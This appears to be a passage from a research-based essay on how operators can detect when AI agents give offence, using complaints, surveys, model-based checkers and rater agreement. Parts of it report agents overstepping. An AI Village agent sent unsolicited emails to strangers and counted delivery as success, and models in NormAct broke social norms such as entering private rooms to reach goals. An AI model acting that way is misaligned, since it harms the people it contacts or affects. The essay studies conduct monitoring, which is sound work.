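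The figure is higher when users judge for themselves. Saito and colleagues used 107 English conversations with ChatGPT in which the users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 user messages, 147 (17.8%) came straight after such a reply. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) counted as feedback any message that showed how the user had received the previous answer, including rephrased requests and requests for more detail. They labelled 109 conversations from two public collections turn by turn and found such feedback, little of it praise, in more than half of the later user messages.

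The users and tasks differed, so subtracting one figure from another won't show how many people hide their feelings. But an operator who relies on ratings clearly misses most of what users reveal in other ways.

Language models can recognise some annoyance in text. In the Google study, the automatic labels matched the judgement of human readers in 75% of a sample, and in 85% of the negative cases. The program at first mislabelled pasted error messages as anger, so the team added a step that separated the developer's own words from the pasted text. The readers were still judging tone, however, and could not know what the developers felt. Developers with a more negative average tone were slightly less likely to return in the following weeks, but the correlation was only 0.15, so tone accounted for about 2% of the variation in who came back. Leaving is therefore weak evidence of annoyance, at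 least for a tool people use at work.

Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues (2024), in *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!*, had already compared a language model with the keyword search that their company used to find frustrated customers. The model did best, with a relative gain of 16% in F1, a score that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Explicit complaints like the one in the title are easy to find. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, the harder task of finding every piece of feedback in whole conversations. It found 35.9% of the feedback, and 61.1% of its flags were correct. Newer models may well do better.

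The text also contains only limited evidence of dissatisfaction. Saito and colleagues scored detectors by average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged messages that came from dissatisfied users, averaged over strict and lenient settings. Flagging messages at random would score 17.8%. GPT-5.1 reached 26.1%, and the best detector, a small classifier trained on the same collection, reached 33.2%. That classifier scored 32.0% when it read only the chatbot's answer, so including the user's reply raised its score by just 1.2 percentage points.

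The examples show why. One user asked for an Instagram profile text for a watch shop, got a flowery one and wrote back "SHORTER". Another asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick, then for "5 more". Both users marked the answer they got as dissatisfying, though the second user's requests could just as easily have come from someone enjoying the list. A Japanese user told the chatbot that it was wrong and that the programme in question was on television at that moment, but did not mark the answer as dissatisfying.

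Dissatisfaction is hard to recognise in a short message read on its own. Dissatisfied messages that became easier to detect alongside the user's previous message averaged 10.4 words, while those that were easy to detect in every set-up averaged 27.6. Both groups came from dissatisfied users, so the comparison does not show that dissatisfied people write less. A change of style from one message to the next helped detection in English but not in Polish, Spanish or Japanese, though the samples in those languages were very small.

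A text interface can also record how people read. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) tracked the mouse movements of 59 paid workers and used webcams to track their gaze. Adding these signals raised a model's accuracy from 55% to 64% when predicting the workers' preferences. This gain is useful for comparing answers, but users who discovered they had been tracked without their consent would have a new reason to take offence.

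### Wrong answers and bad manners

Most of these studies do not separate an offence from a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues sort negative feedback into rephrasing, corrections with or without a solution, and requests for clarification, so "don't talk to me like a child" would go in the same category as "the capital is Canberra". *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) has a category for frustration with ChatGPT, which was among the strongest predictors that a user would stop engaging, but almost all its examples are of the form "ur wrong".

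*Putting HUMANS first* (2026) classified 621 cases of dissatisfaction with models that talk aloud. People complained about the manner of the conversation in 56.7% of cases, for example because the voice was monotonous or the answer too long, and about failure at the task in 23.7%. An operator who checks only whether answers are correct would miss the larger group. But few people would feel wronged by a dull voice, so most of these complaints about manner are probably not offences. The coding guide in *DIAL* (2025) separates confusion, such as when a chatbot invents facts about the user, from frustration, such as when a chatbot ignores a user's wish to end the session and keeps asking questions. Ignoring that wish is an offence in the full sense, and an operator can see it fairly clearly in a log because the user has said they want to leave.

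*Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) separates norms that a chatbot should observe towards the user from norms between people that it should know about when it gives advice. An operator would need this distinction. But the paper tests the scheme on prompts written by a model and uses another model to judge the answers, so its results do not show how often real users take offence.

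An objection may also reflect one person's taste. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, used a model to classify feedback from real conversations, and it judged that only 47.9% should apply to everyone who asks the same question. Their example of feedback that should not is a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. Likewise, if a user objects to being addressed by first name, the chatbot has good reason to stop doing it with that user but much less reason to stop doing it with everybody.

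*SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) studied offences directly, in simulated group chats. Each group followed an unstated norm, such as answering bad news with a dark joke instead of sympathy. Another language model played the other members, who showed their disapproval when the model under test broke the norm. Within three turns, the six tested models apologised, backed down or changed their style after 80.4% of direct rebukes, but only 61.4% of mocking parodies. Claude Opus 4.7 did best overall, at 84.3%, and Mistral Medium 3.1 worst, at 57.6%.

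Models are evidently worse at recognising a rebuke when it is ironic. But the simulated members expressed at least some disapproval in over 99% of the chats in which the model broke the norm. Jacniacki and Bilski note that real groups often respond with selective silence, which leaves the agent with no reply to interpret.

Praise is not proof of good conduct either. Liu and colleagues found that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because users praised the model for complying with improper requests. A user might be delighted with an insulting letter that a chatbot has written to the neighbours. The neighbours would object to the letter, but they can't rate the chatbot's response.

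### Silence from people who are not users

An agent can affect people who never chose to deal with it, such as the strangers who received the AI Village emails or someone an agent describes in a published article. These people may not know who runs the agent or how to contact its operator. Someone the agent writes about may never see the text.

A stranger who doesn't answer an email may have liked it, not cared about it, or never seen it because it went to a spam folder. An angry recipient may also keep quiet, because replying takes more of their time and could bring another email. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) suggests that language models are prone to misjudge this. It compared models' predictions of how people react to a breach of a norm with the reactions that people themselves thought fitting. The models expected far more open confrontation and gossip than people did, although some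 models more often predicted that strangers would do nothing. An agent that expects offended people to protest will tend to interpret silence as approval.

Silence is weak evidence of whether a recipient took offence. If an email pleases half of its 1,000 recipients and offends the other half, and 10% of the pleased people reply but only 2% of the offended people do, then 450 pleased people and 490 offended people stay silent. The probability that a given recipient took offence rises only from 50% before the agent checks its inbox to 52% after it finds no reply from them. Silence would be good evidence of approval only if offended people nearly always complained.

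### Estimating offence from complaints

Complaints can still give a rough idea of how many people are offended, if the operator is willing to assume how many offended people complain:

estimated number of offended people = number of complaints ÷ share of offended people who complain

If one offended person in 50 complains, two complaints imply about 100 offended people. The rate of one in 50 is only an illustration. At one in 10, the same two complaints would imply about 20 people, and at one in 200, about 400. The true rate must depend on how bad the offence was, how easy it is to complain and who received the message. Someone with a large following can easily complain in public and may prompt others to join in. Those later complaints are weaker evidence of how many people were offended.

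Chance adds more uncertainty. Even if each offended person has a one in 50 chance of complaining, independently of the others, two complaints give a 95% confidence interval of about 12 to about 360 offended people. If 100 people are offended, there is a 13% chance that none of them complains, so an operator who receives no complaints can't conclude that nobody was offended.

If the agent wrote to only 80 people, it can't have offended 100 of them, so the operator should suspect that the assumed rate is too low or that the two complaints were partly due to chance.

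### Asking people, and what it costs

An operator can replace the assumed complaint rate with a measured one by asking a random sample of recipients what they thought. If the operator estimates from the sample that 500 of 5,000 recipients took offence, and ten of those 500 had complained, the complaint rate was one in 50.

Many people won't answer when asked whether they were offended. Suppose the operator asks 100 recipients and 40 answer, eight of whom (20%) say they took offence. The true share among all 100 could be anywhere from 8%, if none of the 60 who didn't answer were offended, to 68%, if all of them were. Asking more people would not narrow this range unless a larger share of them answered.

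Asking also annoys people. Liu and colleagues warn that requests for feedback can disrupt a conversation, and Nam and colleagues attribute the small number of ratings to developers not wanting to interrupt their work. A chatbot can keep the annoyance low by asking a single question at the end of a small share of conversations. For strangers, the survey is a second unwanted message, and the people most irritated by the first will resent it most, so the survey should be short, come from a named person and go to each recipient only once.

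An easy way to object takes less effort from recipients. The operator could promise in each email that a reply of "stop" will end all contact, with no explanation needed, and give the address of a person who handles complaints. The operator would then have to pay someone to read the complaints, keep a list of people the agent must not contact, and prevent the agent from answering "stop" with another message. Objections may also contain information that the agent could not have worked out alone. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise faulty answers from real conversations, the larger model fixed 89% with the user's comment and 70% without it, while the smaller one fixed 53% and 26%. Another model scored the revisions, and it agreed only weakly with human checkers on real conversations, so the exact gains are uncertain. However, an objection comes only after the offence, and the person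 who suffered the offence has to report it.

Seeking consent first can prevent the offence, but the agent then reaches far fewer people. If 300 of 1,000 strangers would have welcomed a message but only 50 of those 300 answer a request for permission, 250 miss something they would have liked. The request is also an unsolicited message, unless the agent uses a channel that the person has already opened, such as a newsletter sign-up or a form that invites proposals. Some messages can't wait for permission, because a company might never agree to receive a customer's complaint or a warning about a security flaw. If the company publishes an address for such messages, that can stand in for consent.

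## Using an AI model to check the agent's conduct

An operator can use a language model to check a transcript or frames from a video for norm violations by the agent. This can work even when the recipient doesn't react, because the model evaluates the agent's conduct directly.

The operator can run the check before or after the agent acts. Checking a draft or a plan can prevent an offence, but the check has to run on every action and delays each one. A check on the finished exchange comes too late for that, but it can take the person's reply into account.

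A model checking an agent's conduct can judge only what it reads. If it had read only the text of the AI Village email to Rob Pike, it would probably have approved it, because people objected mostly to things outside the text, such as how the agent had got his address. To be useful, the check also needs to include those facts.

### The SHREC benchmark

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Social Human Robot Embodied Conversation (SHREC) Dataset*, tested how well models spot social errors in real conversations with a robot. They collected 403 videos, more than 3,500 minutes, of people talking to Jibo, a tabletop robot that can speak, turn its head and body and show things on a screen, but can't move around or pick anything up. The videos came from three earlier studies. In one, Jibo ran on ChatGPT and swapped personal stories with people. In the other two, Jibo coached people in positive psychology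 in student dormitories and private homes.

Three trained undergraduates watched the videos and marked the moments when Jibo handled the conversation well or made a social error. For each moment, they recorded which of seven aspects of social behaviour it involved, such as emotions, turn-taking or social norms, and explained their choice. For errors, they also wrote what the robot should have done. They made 10,353 annotations, 43% of which marked errors. The annotators agreed on 91.3% of the segments that more than one of them had marked.

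Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) give examples in the appendices to an earlier version of the paper. Jibo asked one user how things were going, got a flat "ok" and replied "sweet". Another user left the room, and Jibo went ahead with face recognition anyway. A third was plainly angry about the robot's mistakes, and Jibo told them to stay positive when the annotators thought it should have apologised.

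The team then gave eight tasks to 18 models, counting variants separately, such as GPT-4o with and without worked examples. The table shows the share of correct answers. The best model varies from row to row.

| Task | Random guessing | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this an error, good conduct or neither? | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Is this an error or not? | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Which of the seven aspects does it involve? (every one must be right) | under 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
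| Does it involve more than one aspect? | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| What had the user said before the robot spoke? | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| How did the robot respond to the user? | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Why was this an error? | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| What should the robot have done instead? | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The scores in the first two rows matter most to someone who wants an automatic checker, and they are poor. Half of the segments in the detection sample were errors, so a program that always answered "error" would have scored 0.50 on both tasks. That is higher than every model's score on the first task and only 0.05 below the best model's score on the second. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o with worked examples scored 0.40 on the second task, which is worse than chance. Models were particularly bad at spotting turn-taking errors and breaches of social norms, the two groups closest to offences.

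The sample also contains far more errors than everyday use would. If errors occurred in 2% of moments, as assumed earlier for reaction detectors, a checker that correctly classified 55% of errors and 55% of ordinary moments would be right in only about 2.4% of its alerts. Even at the human level of 77%, only 6.4% of alerts would be right.

People also disagreed with the original labels on almost a quarter of the segments, although the annotators had mostly agreed with each other while watching whole videos. One likely reason is that a short segment leaves out much of what makes a remark inappropriate. The labels come from observers, so they don't show whether the person talking to Jibo took offence.

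The tested models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and far stronger ones have since replaced them, so the 0.55 is a poor guide to what a current model can do. Lee and colleagues share the recordings with researchers who apply, and a developer who gets access could run a newer model on the same tasks before relying on it.

### Was noticing harder than correcting?

In the table, the best model comes close to people at choosing a correction but not at spotting the error. It is fairer to measure both against random guessing. The best model's margin over guessing was about a fifth of people's margin in spotting errors (0.05 against 0.27) and about four-fifths in choosing a correction (0.28 against 0.34). The same pattern appears within a single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose the right correction 45% of the time but did worse than chance at detection. If this holds generally, an agent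 that learns it has given offence can often work out what it should have done, so developers should put most of their effort into detection.

The difference may not be this large. In the correction task, the model was told that an error had occurred and picked from five options, whereas an agent in real use has to think of a remedy itself. The four wrong options were corrections for other errors, and Lee and colleagues chose only errors that involved different aspects of social behaviour. In one item, the user tells Jibo that it is facing the wrong way, and one option is that it should have helped the user log their mood. A model can rule that out without understanding what went wrong. The team acknowledges that such options may make the task too easy. They also point out that a remedy for one error sometimes suits another, so a sensible choice can count as wrong. This may partly explain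 why people scored only 0.54, and it makes the models look closer to human performance than they are.

Adding worked examples to the prompt also raised GPT-4o's score for corrections from 0.39 to 0.48, but lowered its detection score from 0.50 to 0.40. Lee and colleagues suggest that examples may help by showing a model what the three annotators tend to count as an error, in which case part of the gain came from matching those annotators' habits.

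The video may also have limited the models' performance. The released recordings contain one frame per second, and models that take images received 15 frames from each segment. Frames that far apart can miss a glance or a half-second pause, and a transcript may not show that two people spoke at once. The annotators relied on speech for 92% of the items in the correction task but 76% in the error-detection task, so the correction task suited models that are better with words than with images.

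Even so, the frame rate can't explain most of the gap. A model that missed every error in the remaining 24% but made no other mistakes would have scored 0.88. GPT-4o scored 0.50 both with and without images. The transcripts may be part of the problem, because annotators usually counted delays and interruptions as matters of speech, and plain text conveys timing badly.

Detecting violations was therefore probably harder for these models than correcting them, though by less than the scores suggest. A fairer test would have models write their own corrections and ask the people who were offended to judge those corrections.

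### Models know what people usually think

Models do far better when somebody describes the situation in words. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 places into 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. They had 555 Americans rate how appropriate the behaviour was, from 0 to 9. Each person rated 50 scenarios, giving about 40 ratings per scenario. They then asked models to estimate the average rating for each scenario.

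GPT-4.5's estimates were off from the group's view by 0.68 points on average, a smaller error than any of the 555 participants made. With its estimates rounded to whole numbers, as participants' had to be, it still beat 553 of them. On the same terms, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 96.0%.

The comparison favours the models, because they had to predict the average opinion while people gave their own. Someone who sincerely sees nothing wrong with singing on a bus therefore counts as inaccurate. But a checker roughly has to predict the general view, and the models evidently do that well.

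People rated mumbling at the cinema 4.0 on average, but all four models rated it below 2. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the models relied on mumbling's generally bad reputation, whereas in a cinema it is the considerate way to talk. All four models rated kissing at the cinema as more acceptable than people did, perhaps because films and novels show the couple's enjoyment more often than the annoyance of the person behind them. A similar imbalance in training text may explain the thank-you emails.

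The ratings apply only to Americans. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) tested models on other societies and found what its title states. The ratings also concern what people do, and an agent may have to meet a stricter standard. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants judged various ways of splitting a sum of money with another person. They rated most splits as less appropriate when a language model had decided on someone's behalf than when a person had decided. A checker that tests whether conduct would be acceptable from a colleague may therefore approve conduct that people would resent from an agent.

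### Models do worse when they have to read the scene

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on video instead of descriptions. It used 1,077 clips filmed with head-mounted cameras and 1,853 questions about what the wearer should do next. In one clip, a hiking companion is stuck in the mud, so helping conflicts with staying safe. The model had to choose the best of five actions and the best of five justifications. People got both right 92.4% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did so 53.7% of the time with the video and 22.1% without it.

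This benchmark also used one frame per second, but when the researchers read through the models' reasoning on 100 tasks, they attributed fewer than 25% of the errors to misperceiving the scene and more than 70% to misjudging how to behave under social norms.

As with SHREC, the score depends heavily on which wrong options are offered. *NoRA* (2026) calls the multiple-choice format "under-diagnostic". In *EgoGapBench*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 543 of the EgoNormia questions to Gemini 3 Flash, a newer model, and it chose the right action 66.9% of the time. When they replaced the option "none of the above" with something that another person in the clip was doing, accuracy fell to 32.4%, and the model chose the new option more than half the time. Using an action from an unrelated clip instead reduced accuracy only to 62.6%. The model evidently tended to choose what somebody else in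 the clip was doing, whether or not the camera wearer ought to do it.

The 66.9% is also an imperfect measure of progress since the original test, because it covers only the choice of action and the 543 questions seem to be easier than the full set. GPT-4o scored 45.1% on the choice of action in the original benchmark and 56.7% on this selection.

### How a model can know a norm and miss its breach

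To recognise a breach, a model has to find the relevant details in the scene, connect them with a norm and apply that norm to what the agent did. Questions about stated norms skip the first step because the person who wrote the description has already picked out the details. This may be why GPT-4o did no better than guessing on SHREC but reached 98.75% accuracy in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), which tested five norms in text. When that paper's test used images instead of text, GPT-4o scored 92.5%.

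The clearest evidence comes from *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro in 550 simulated scenes. Each model received a first-person picture and an ordinary goal, and had to plan a robot's actions. The robot could always reach the goal either by following a social norm or by breaking it, such as by using a crossing or going straight through traffic. The instructions never mentioned the norm, but the picture always contained the evidence for it.

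The plans reached the goal 67.4% of the time but followed the norm only 24.7%. Compliance rose to 43.9% when the researchers named a broad category, such as traffic rules, and to 63.8% when they stated the exact rule. In scenes with a private room, the models stayed out 0.7% of the time without a hint and 71.3% when given the rule.

The team then gave Gemini 3 Pro several kinds of help:

| Help given to the model | Plans that followed the norm |
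|---|---|
| None | 21.6% |
| Five general norms retrieved from a database | 24.5% |
| The broad category of norm | 43.5% |
| A description of the relevant details in the scene | 67.1% |
| The exact rule | 70.4% |

General norms made almost no difference, presumably because the model already knew them. A description of the relevant details worked nearly as well as the rule, even though it mentioned no norm and recommended no action. The model could infer the norm once it was told, for example, who owned the object on the table. But the people who wrote the descriptions knew which norm was at stake, so they had already done the hardest part, which was picking out the relevant details.

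This suggests that a checker should list the socially relevant facts before judging the agent's conduct. For an email, these would include who the recipient is, whether they made contact first, how the agent got the address and how many similar messages it has sent. Software can fill in most of that list from the agent's log without social insight. Listing the facts is harder for a robot. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to write hints from the picture and the goal. The hints raised Gemini's compliance to 50.2%, but the small model identified the right norm in only 67.3% of scenes.

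A model can also recognise a norm and still put its goal first. As the hints became more explicit, the researchers found fewer failures to recognise the norm but more plans that sacrificed the norm to the goal or the goal to the norm. Such plans rose from 6.8% of all trials without a hint to 21.9% when the hint stated the exact rule. A checker that doesn't also have to finish the task might avoid this conflict, which is one argument for separating checking from acting.

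A model can't know some norms in advance because they exist only in one office, club or online forum. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with 50 made-up rules, such as a forbidden area or a queue that must zigzag. A model joining as a newcomer had 200 steps to work out the rule, while a red cross marked anyone who broke it. In 55.3% of trials, the best model then completed its task without breaking the rule. Models sometimes corrected themselves after getting a cross, but they learned little from seeing others get one. An operator who sends an agent into an established community should therefore write down the local customs for both the agent and the checker.

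### Visual mistakes and inconsistent answers

Newer models are better at visual perception but still unreliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, on 544 questions that people find easy. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). A model checking a robot's conduct could make the same mistakes when judging whether the robot stood too close to someone or which of two people it turned its back on.

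More reasoning does little to fix this. When the researchers reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its reliability score fell by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3.1 on visual ones. If the model has misread a scene, having it reason longer about the same frames may improve its argument without correcting the misreading.

The answers also vary across attempts and similar questions. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. The team then grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and counted a set as solved only if the model answered all four correctly on four attempts each. The same models solved an average of 85.8% of the sets. None of the questions tested norms, and the researchers had selected them because they made models fail, so the figures don't carry over directly to a norm checker.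 But a checker's small error rate would also add up over many emails. If it was right about 97% of emails, with independent errors, it would have only an 11% chance of judging all 73 emails in Claude Opus 4.5's Sent folder correctly.

Asking the checker several times would help with only some of this. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got right on some attempts and wrong on others, which repeated checks can reveal. The other half came from questions that it got wrong on all six attempts. A checker will repeat such an error each time, and people could easily mistake its consistency for confidence.

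In 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved a familiar puzzle without noticing that a detail had changed. The same kind of mistake could make it miss an offence. A thank-you letter to a stranger looks familiar, for example, and the model could easily overlook how its meaning changes when the sender is a machine.

### When the agent checks itself

Having the agent review its own conduct takes the fewest resources. The agent already has the full record, and the review needs only a little more computing time. However, the same misjudgement that caused an offence can also lead the agent to approve it.

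The AI Village agents checked only whether their emails were delivered. Opus never checked whether Pike wanted the email, because it assumed he would. A review by the same agent would probably have made the same assumption.

A check can lose most of its benefit if the reviewer makes the same errors as the agent. Suppose ten of an agent's next 200 messages would cause offence, and the reviewer catches 80% of offensive messages, so two get through. Suppose instead that six of the ten come from an error the reviewer also makes, such as assuming that everyone enjoys praise, and that it passes all six. It catches about three of the other four, so about seven get through. These numbers are made up, but in both cases the operator would see a reviewer that regularly finds problems and seems to be working.

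An agent and its reviewer can share a belief because of something in the conversation or because of their training. In one conversation, the goal of collecting "verified acts" made every sent email look like a success. A fresh copy of the model, given the facts without the agent's reasoning, would avoid that kind of influence. If the belief comes from training, the fresh copy has it too.

The wording of the question probably also matters. Zhao and colleagues found that naming a broad category of norm raised compliance by 19 percentage points, so "Does this break any expectation about contacting strangers?" may work much better than "Is this all right?" But they gave their hints before the model made its plan, and a model may be less willing to find fault with a plan it has already made. The AI Village agents explained the problem well once a person pointed it out, which suggests that they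 could have answered a specific question if someone had asked it earlier.

Using a different model as the reviewer helps less than one might hope. Strimling and colleagues compared the errors of their four models and found that they tended to lean the same way, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.60, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical patterns. Models from different companies did not always have less similar errors. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, both from OpenAI, had a correlation of 0.48, while GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 0.60. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest, at 0.29. Kelly and colleagues saw a similar overlap in the newer models. In one set of four spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question.

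An operator can measure how much the reviewer's beliefs overlap with the agent's by having it review the agent's past actions, some that people complained about and some that they welcomed. If the reviewer fails to flag an action that drew complaints, that shows a belief it shares with the agent. For messages to strangers, the AI Village staff eventually replaced the reviewer with a person, who is slow but does not share the model's training.

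## Judging conduct on which people disagree

Once a complaint, a detector or a reviewer has singled out an act, somebody has to decide whether it was an offence. People often disagree about that, as they did over the AI Village emails, and they can disagree for quite different reasons. Suppose a delivery robot in an office breaks into a conversation between two colleagues to announce a parcel. Two onlookers might disagree about it in any of these ways:

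| Source of disagreement | One onlooker | The other |
|---|---|---|
| Different norms | "Nobody should interrupt a conversation for a parcel" | "A quick interruption is normal in an office" |
| Different readings of the situation | "They were having a serious talk" | "They were chatting while they waited for it" |
| Different standards for machines | "A colleague could do that, but a machine should wait" | "I'd judge it as I would a colleague" |
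| Different degrees of minding | "It was rude, and I'm still annoyed" | "It was rude, but who cares?" |

It helps to know which of these is causing the disagreement, because more facts about the conversation can settle whether it was serious but not whether it is acceptable for people to interrupt each other for a parcel.

Some disagreement arises because individual annotators are inconsistent. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on disagreement among annotators, cites a study in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time. Annotators who contradict themselves that often will also contradict each other, even if they hold the same norms. A designer can measure this inconsistency by showing each annotator some clips twice.

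### Different norms and different readings

*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest body of evidence on culture, a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 everyday norms. Societies with a more individualistic morality tended to be more permissive in general, especially about vulgar behaviour, but stricter about behaviour with bad consequences in a particular situation. A robot that swears may therefore cause trouble in different countries from a robot that disturbs people.

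Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025) describes the similarities between countries as much greater than the differences, and Strimling says in it that the research shows a deep and widespread commonality. If so, a designer can probably start from one set of norms and adjust how strictly the agent applies them in each country. The adjustments will need updating, because over about twenty years norms became more permissive overall but stricter about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. Old labels could therefore be too lenient about the conduct that offends people most.

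However, a person's country may not reveal much about their norms. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which moral values influenced judgements of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background did.

Two people with the same norm can still disagree because they see the situation differently. Giuliani's coders disagreed in this way when one took a robot's behaviour for a technical fault and another for a social error. Robot researchers usually call the relevant facts the social context, but *The Social Context of Human-Robot Interactions* (Thompson, Candon and Vázquez, 2025) found that only four of 58 papers that made substantial use of the term defined it. It defines social context as the attributes of the agents, of their environment and of the associations between them that influence the interaction.

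Attributes of the agents include their roles. In a care home, a robot may need to treat residents, staff and visitors differently. The environment includes the local norms of a place, such as being quiet in a library. Associations include relationships, such as that between teacher and pupil. People outside the interaction can matter too. A robot guiding a visitor through an office may need to speak more softly if the people working there are listening.

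Thompson and colleagues wrote their model for robots with bodies, but its headings also apply to an agent that sends email. The sender and recipient of an email are in different environments, and each may misjudge the other's, as when a cheerful message reaches someone at a funeral.

Relationships with AI are especially uncertain. *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms* (Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues, 2025) calls for research on what people expect from an AI system in different kinds of relationship. For example, users may welcome a chatbot's question about their divorce if they treat it as a friend, but find the question intrusive if they treat it as a search engine.

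People can also notice different things in the same exchange. Williams, Wharton and Jagoe (2021), in *Mutual (Mis)understanding*, argue that what stands out to an autistic person may not stand out to a non-autistic person, and that understanding takes more effort when neither recognises the mismatch. On this view, both people contribute to the difficulty. The argument is theoretical, but it is a good reason not to assume that a recipient who disagrees with a rater has misread the situation.

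When two raters disagree about an agent's conduct, the designer can look for the cause by giving both the same written facts about who was present, what those people were doing and what they had asked for. If the raters then agree, they had probably read the situation differently. If they still disagree, the cause is more likely to be their norms, their standards for machines or how much the conduct bothers them.

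### Different standards for machines

People don't always judge a machine as they would a person. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) describes experiments by de Graaf and Malle in which participants rated how desirable, intentional and surprising various behaviours were. They judged some behaviours differently when a robot rather than a human performed them, and others similarly.

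The money-splitting experiments in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* give a more exact measure. In the first, 1,153 British participants rated all 11 ways of splitting £10 in whole pounds between a decision-maker and someone who had to accept the result. Half read that a person had chosen the split, and half that the person had left the choice to a language model. Participants could earn a bonus by giving the most common answer, so their ratings reflect what they believed others would think.

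Participants in both groups rated the equal split as the most appropriate choice. But they rated eight of the splits, including the equal one, lower when the model had decided. The largest gap was 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, about a third of the 0.67 between neighbouring answers. The gap was larger for splits that favoured the decision-maker. Because an equal split is fair, part of the objection may have been to the person handing over the decision at all.

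In the second experiment, 1,505 Americans judged how appropriate it was to reject an offer when doing so left both sides with nothing. Participants found it more acceptable to reject a generous offer from a model than one from a person, but there was no clear difference for stingy offers. They also did not judge a model significantly differently from a person for rejecting a person's offer. People therefore seem to object to a machine more in some roles than in others, and do not hold it to a stricter standard in every role.

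The splits concerned small sums and involved no conversation, so the size of the shift may not carry over to a tactless remark. Evidence from ordinary manners does cover such remarks, but it concerns people, and according to *Social appropriateness in HMI* (human-machine interaction), it is unclear whether findings about appropriateness between people apply to machines. Anyone who collects labels should at least tell the raters that the speaker is a machine, because otherwise they will be judging how a person should have behaved.

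### Noticing an offence and minding it

Breaking a norm doesn't always upset people. *Oh F**k! How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?* (2025) mentions a study that compared insulting, cheating and cursing during a card game. Participants who were insulted or cheated still felt bad afterwards, but those who heard cursing found it amusing. A label of "offence" or "no offence" would not record that difference.

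Individuals also differ in how much they mind unconventional conduct. *Seeing it in others versus doing it yourself* reviews research in which autistic and non-autistic adults listened to recorded conversations. The autistic listeners were as good as the non-autistic listeners at noticing whether remarks were relevant and coherent, and both groups rated the autistic speakers as less competent at conversation than the non-autistic speakers. In other research, autistic adults seemed less likely than non-autistic adults to judge unconventional conversation harshly. The evidence is mixed, but someone who does not object to an odd remark may well have noticed it.

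Raters should judge separately whether the conduct broke an expectation and how much it would have bothered them. Two raters who both say it broke an expectation agree about the norm, even if it would have bothered one of them a lot and the other not at all.

### Cohen's kappa

Annotator agreement is how far people who label the same conduct independently give the same label. Suppose two raters each label 100 clips of an agent's conduct:

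| | Second rater: offence | Second rater: fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: offence | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| First rater: fine | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 clips, so their raw agreement is 0.80. But they would often agree even if they handed out their labels at random. Each says "offence" 30% of the time, so by chance both would say it on 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 of the clips, and both would say "fine" on 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. That makes a chance agreement of 0.58. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that the raters could have achieved:

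kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

Kappa also depends on how common offences are. If both raters had said "offence" on only 2 clips and "fine" on 78, and had split 10 and 10 as before, their raw agreement would still be 0.80, but chance agreement would rise to 0.79 and kappa would fall to 0.05. That low figure is informative, because the raters would agree on just 2 of the 22 clips that either of them called an offence. But readers can't compare kappas from two sets of clips without knowing how many offences each set contains.

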